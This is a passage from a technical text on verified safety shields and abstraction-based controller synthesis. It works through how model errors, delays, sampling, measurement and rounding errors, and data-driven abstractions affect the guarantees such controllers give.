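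Compression does not remove the exponential growth. The complete graph still has to fit on a disk, and training has to visit every pair. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that when the equations are known, recomputing successors as needed may be faster than running a network.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof covers the real plant only if the model's equations and disturbance bounds are right. Suppose the plant of the running example actually grows by a factor of 1.7 per step instead of 1.6. The state 1.49 lies in the winning set, and the shield correctly applies full force. The state still moves to 1.53, 1.61, 1.73, 1.94 and then 2.30, because full force can stop this plant's growth only from states up to 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

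A model of the kind SCOTS builds can account for such an error if the engineer knows its size. The neglected term is 0.1x, which is at most 0.2 in the safe set. If the engineer declares a disturbance of up to 0.2 in the next state, the winning set shrinks to [−1, 1], which is safe for the real plant.

If an actuator responds one period late, the engineer has to add the previous input as a state variable, which turns eight cells into 40 when there are five inputs. Treating the delay as a disturbance instead would leave the winning set empty, because the old and new inputs can differ by as much as 2.

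SCOTS does not guarantee *behavior between samples*. This is harmless in the running example, because a single state variable under a constant input moves in one direction and cannot leave the safe set and return within one period. A vehicle can, but if its speed is at most v and the period is τ, it can get at most vτ/2 outside the safe set and still return by the next sample. For the vehicle of Reissig and colleagues, with a speed of 0.9 and a period of 0.3, thickening every obstacle by 0.135 prevents collisions between samples. Computing a tube around the motion, as Kresse and colleagues do, is more precise.

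The CLIPPER results have a related gap. Akinwande and colleagues followed the competition's guidelines and approximated each differential equation with straight-line steps (forward Euler integration). In the running example, a step of one time unit would give a growth factor of 1.47 instead of 1.6. A proof for the approximate system applies to the physical one only if the analysis also bounds the approximation error.

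*Measurement errors* are easy to include as long as they stay within a known bound, but the bound must cover every state variable. A robot that measures only its position might estimate its speed from two readings. If each reading can be off by 1 centimeter and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the speed estimate can be off by 0.2 meters per second even at constant speed. With cells of width 0.02, as in the quadrotor experiment of Zhong and colleagues, that error spans ten cells in each direction.

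*The deployed arithmetic* matters least for a lookup table, where the controller only has to find the right cell and rounding acts like a tiny measurement error. SCOTS doesn't bound the rounding errors in its own edge computation, but an engineer who can bound them separately can add them to the disturbance. For a network with real-valued outputs, a small rounding difference is a small input disturbance, which the model can also include. Rounding matters more for a network that selects the input with the highest score, because it can switch the choice to a completely different input when two scores almost tie. This is another reason to follow Jia and Rinard's advice and check the outputs on the target hardware.

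### When the equations are unknown

A program can also build an abstraction from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. Majumdar and colleagues did this in their experiments, so their correction preserves whatever guarantee the sampled abstraction had. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* distinguishes three kinds of guarantee.

The first requires only independent random samples. The program fits the abstraction's parameters to the samples by convex optimization, and the guarantee has two levels. With confidence 1 − ε₂, the resulting conditions fail on at most a fraction ε₁ of the state space, weighted by how the samples were drawn. For a problem with d unknowns, a sufficient number of samples is

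N ≥ (2/ε₁) · (ln(1/ε₂) + d).

With 11 unknowns, a failure fraction of 1 percent and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, this gives 6,806 samples. Lowering the confidence to 1 − 10⁻⁵ cuts that number by only about a third, while reducing the failure fraction to 0.1 percent requires ten times as many samples. No finite number of samples brings the fraction to zero. This is a serious weakness for safety because the fraction is measured over the state space rather than over trajectories. If the closed loop keeps returning to the bad 1 percent of states, it can fail on every run. The statistical guarantee of a sampled shield does apply to whole runs, but only with the agent that was tested.

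The second kind of guarantee has no failure fraction, but it requires a known Lipschitz constant for the plant. In the running example, the constant is 1.6, so every successor of a cell lies within 0.4 of the one measured from its center, the same margin that the growth bound gives. One experiment is enough for each pair of cell and input, so eight cells and five inputs need forty experiments.

If the samples cover every cell in this way and the plant is deterministic, the guarantee is certain. If the samples are random, it holds with a chosen confidence. In both cases the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the six-dimensional grid would need 10¹⁴ experiments. One-step data also don't include the plant's behavior between sampling times.

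Known structure can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If the plant is linear and the measurements are exact, one sufficiently varied trajectory determines it. Suppose the state of the running example starts at 1, moves to 1.6 under the input 0, and then to 1.56 under the input −1. The only linear equation that fits is x⁺ = 1.6x + u. A linear plant with six state variables and two inputs needs at least eight such steps.

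Another useful property is *monotonicity*, which means that a larger starting state never leads to a smaller successor. In the running example, this means the successors of a cell's two ends bound the successors of every state between them, so two samples per cell and input are enough to find every edge.

Data often arrive while the system is running. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) updates the abstraction after each new sample. The method assumes a known Lipschitz constant and a known range for the noise, but not a known noise distribution. Each sample limits where the plant can go from every nearby state, and the program keeps the tightest limits. Suppose the noise is at most 0.05 and an experiment from 0.75 with the input −0.5 ends at 0.72. If we allow for noise in both this experiment and the next step, the successors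 of the whole cell lie between 0.22 and 1.22, and further samples can only narrow this interval.

As a result, the set of possible successors can only shrink, so the winning set can only grow. If the two assumptions hold, these bounds are certain rather than statistical. The plant must also stay the same, because a sample recorded before a part wore out may give a limit that is no longer true.

The method handles tasks in which a robot must visit a target again and again with probability one. Worst-case edges alone are too pessimistic for these tasks, because if a forward move can leave a car in the same cell, an opponent who picks the worst outcome each time could keep it there forever. Sağlam and colleagues therefore also compute the cells that the car is certain to reach eventually, because of the noise, if the controller keeps repeating the move. The opponent cannot avoid these cells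 forever.

In an experiment by Sağlam and colleagues, a simulated robot had plenty of data from one area and little from five other rooms. As data from each room arrived, the room joined the winning set. Updating the solution took 12 to 19 seconds per room, while solving the game again from scratch took 79 to 173 seconds and gave the same winning set. The robot moved in only two dimensions, and they note that their method, like other grid methods, is hard to scale to systems with many state variables.
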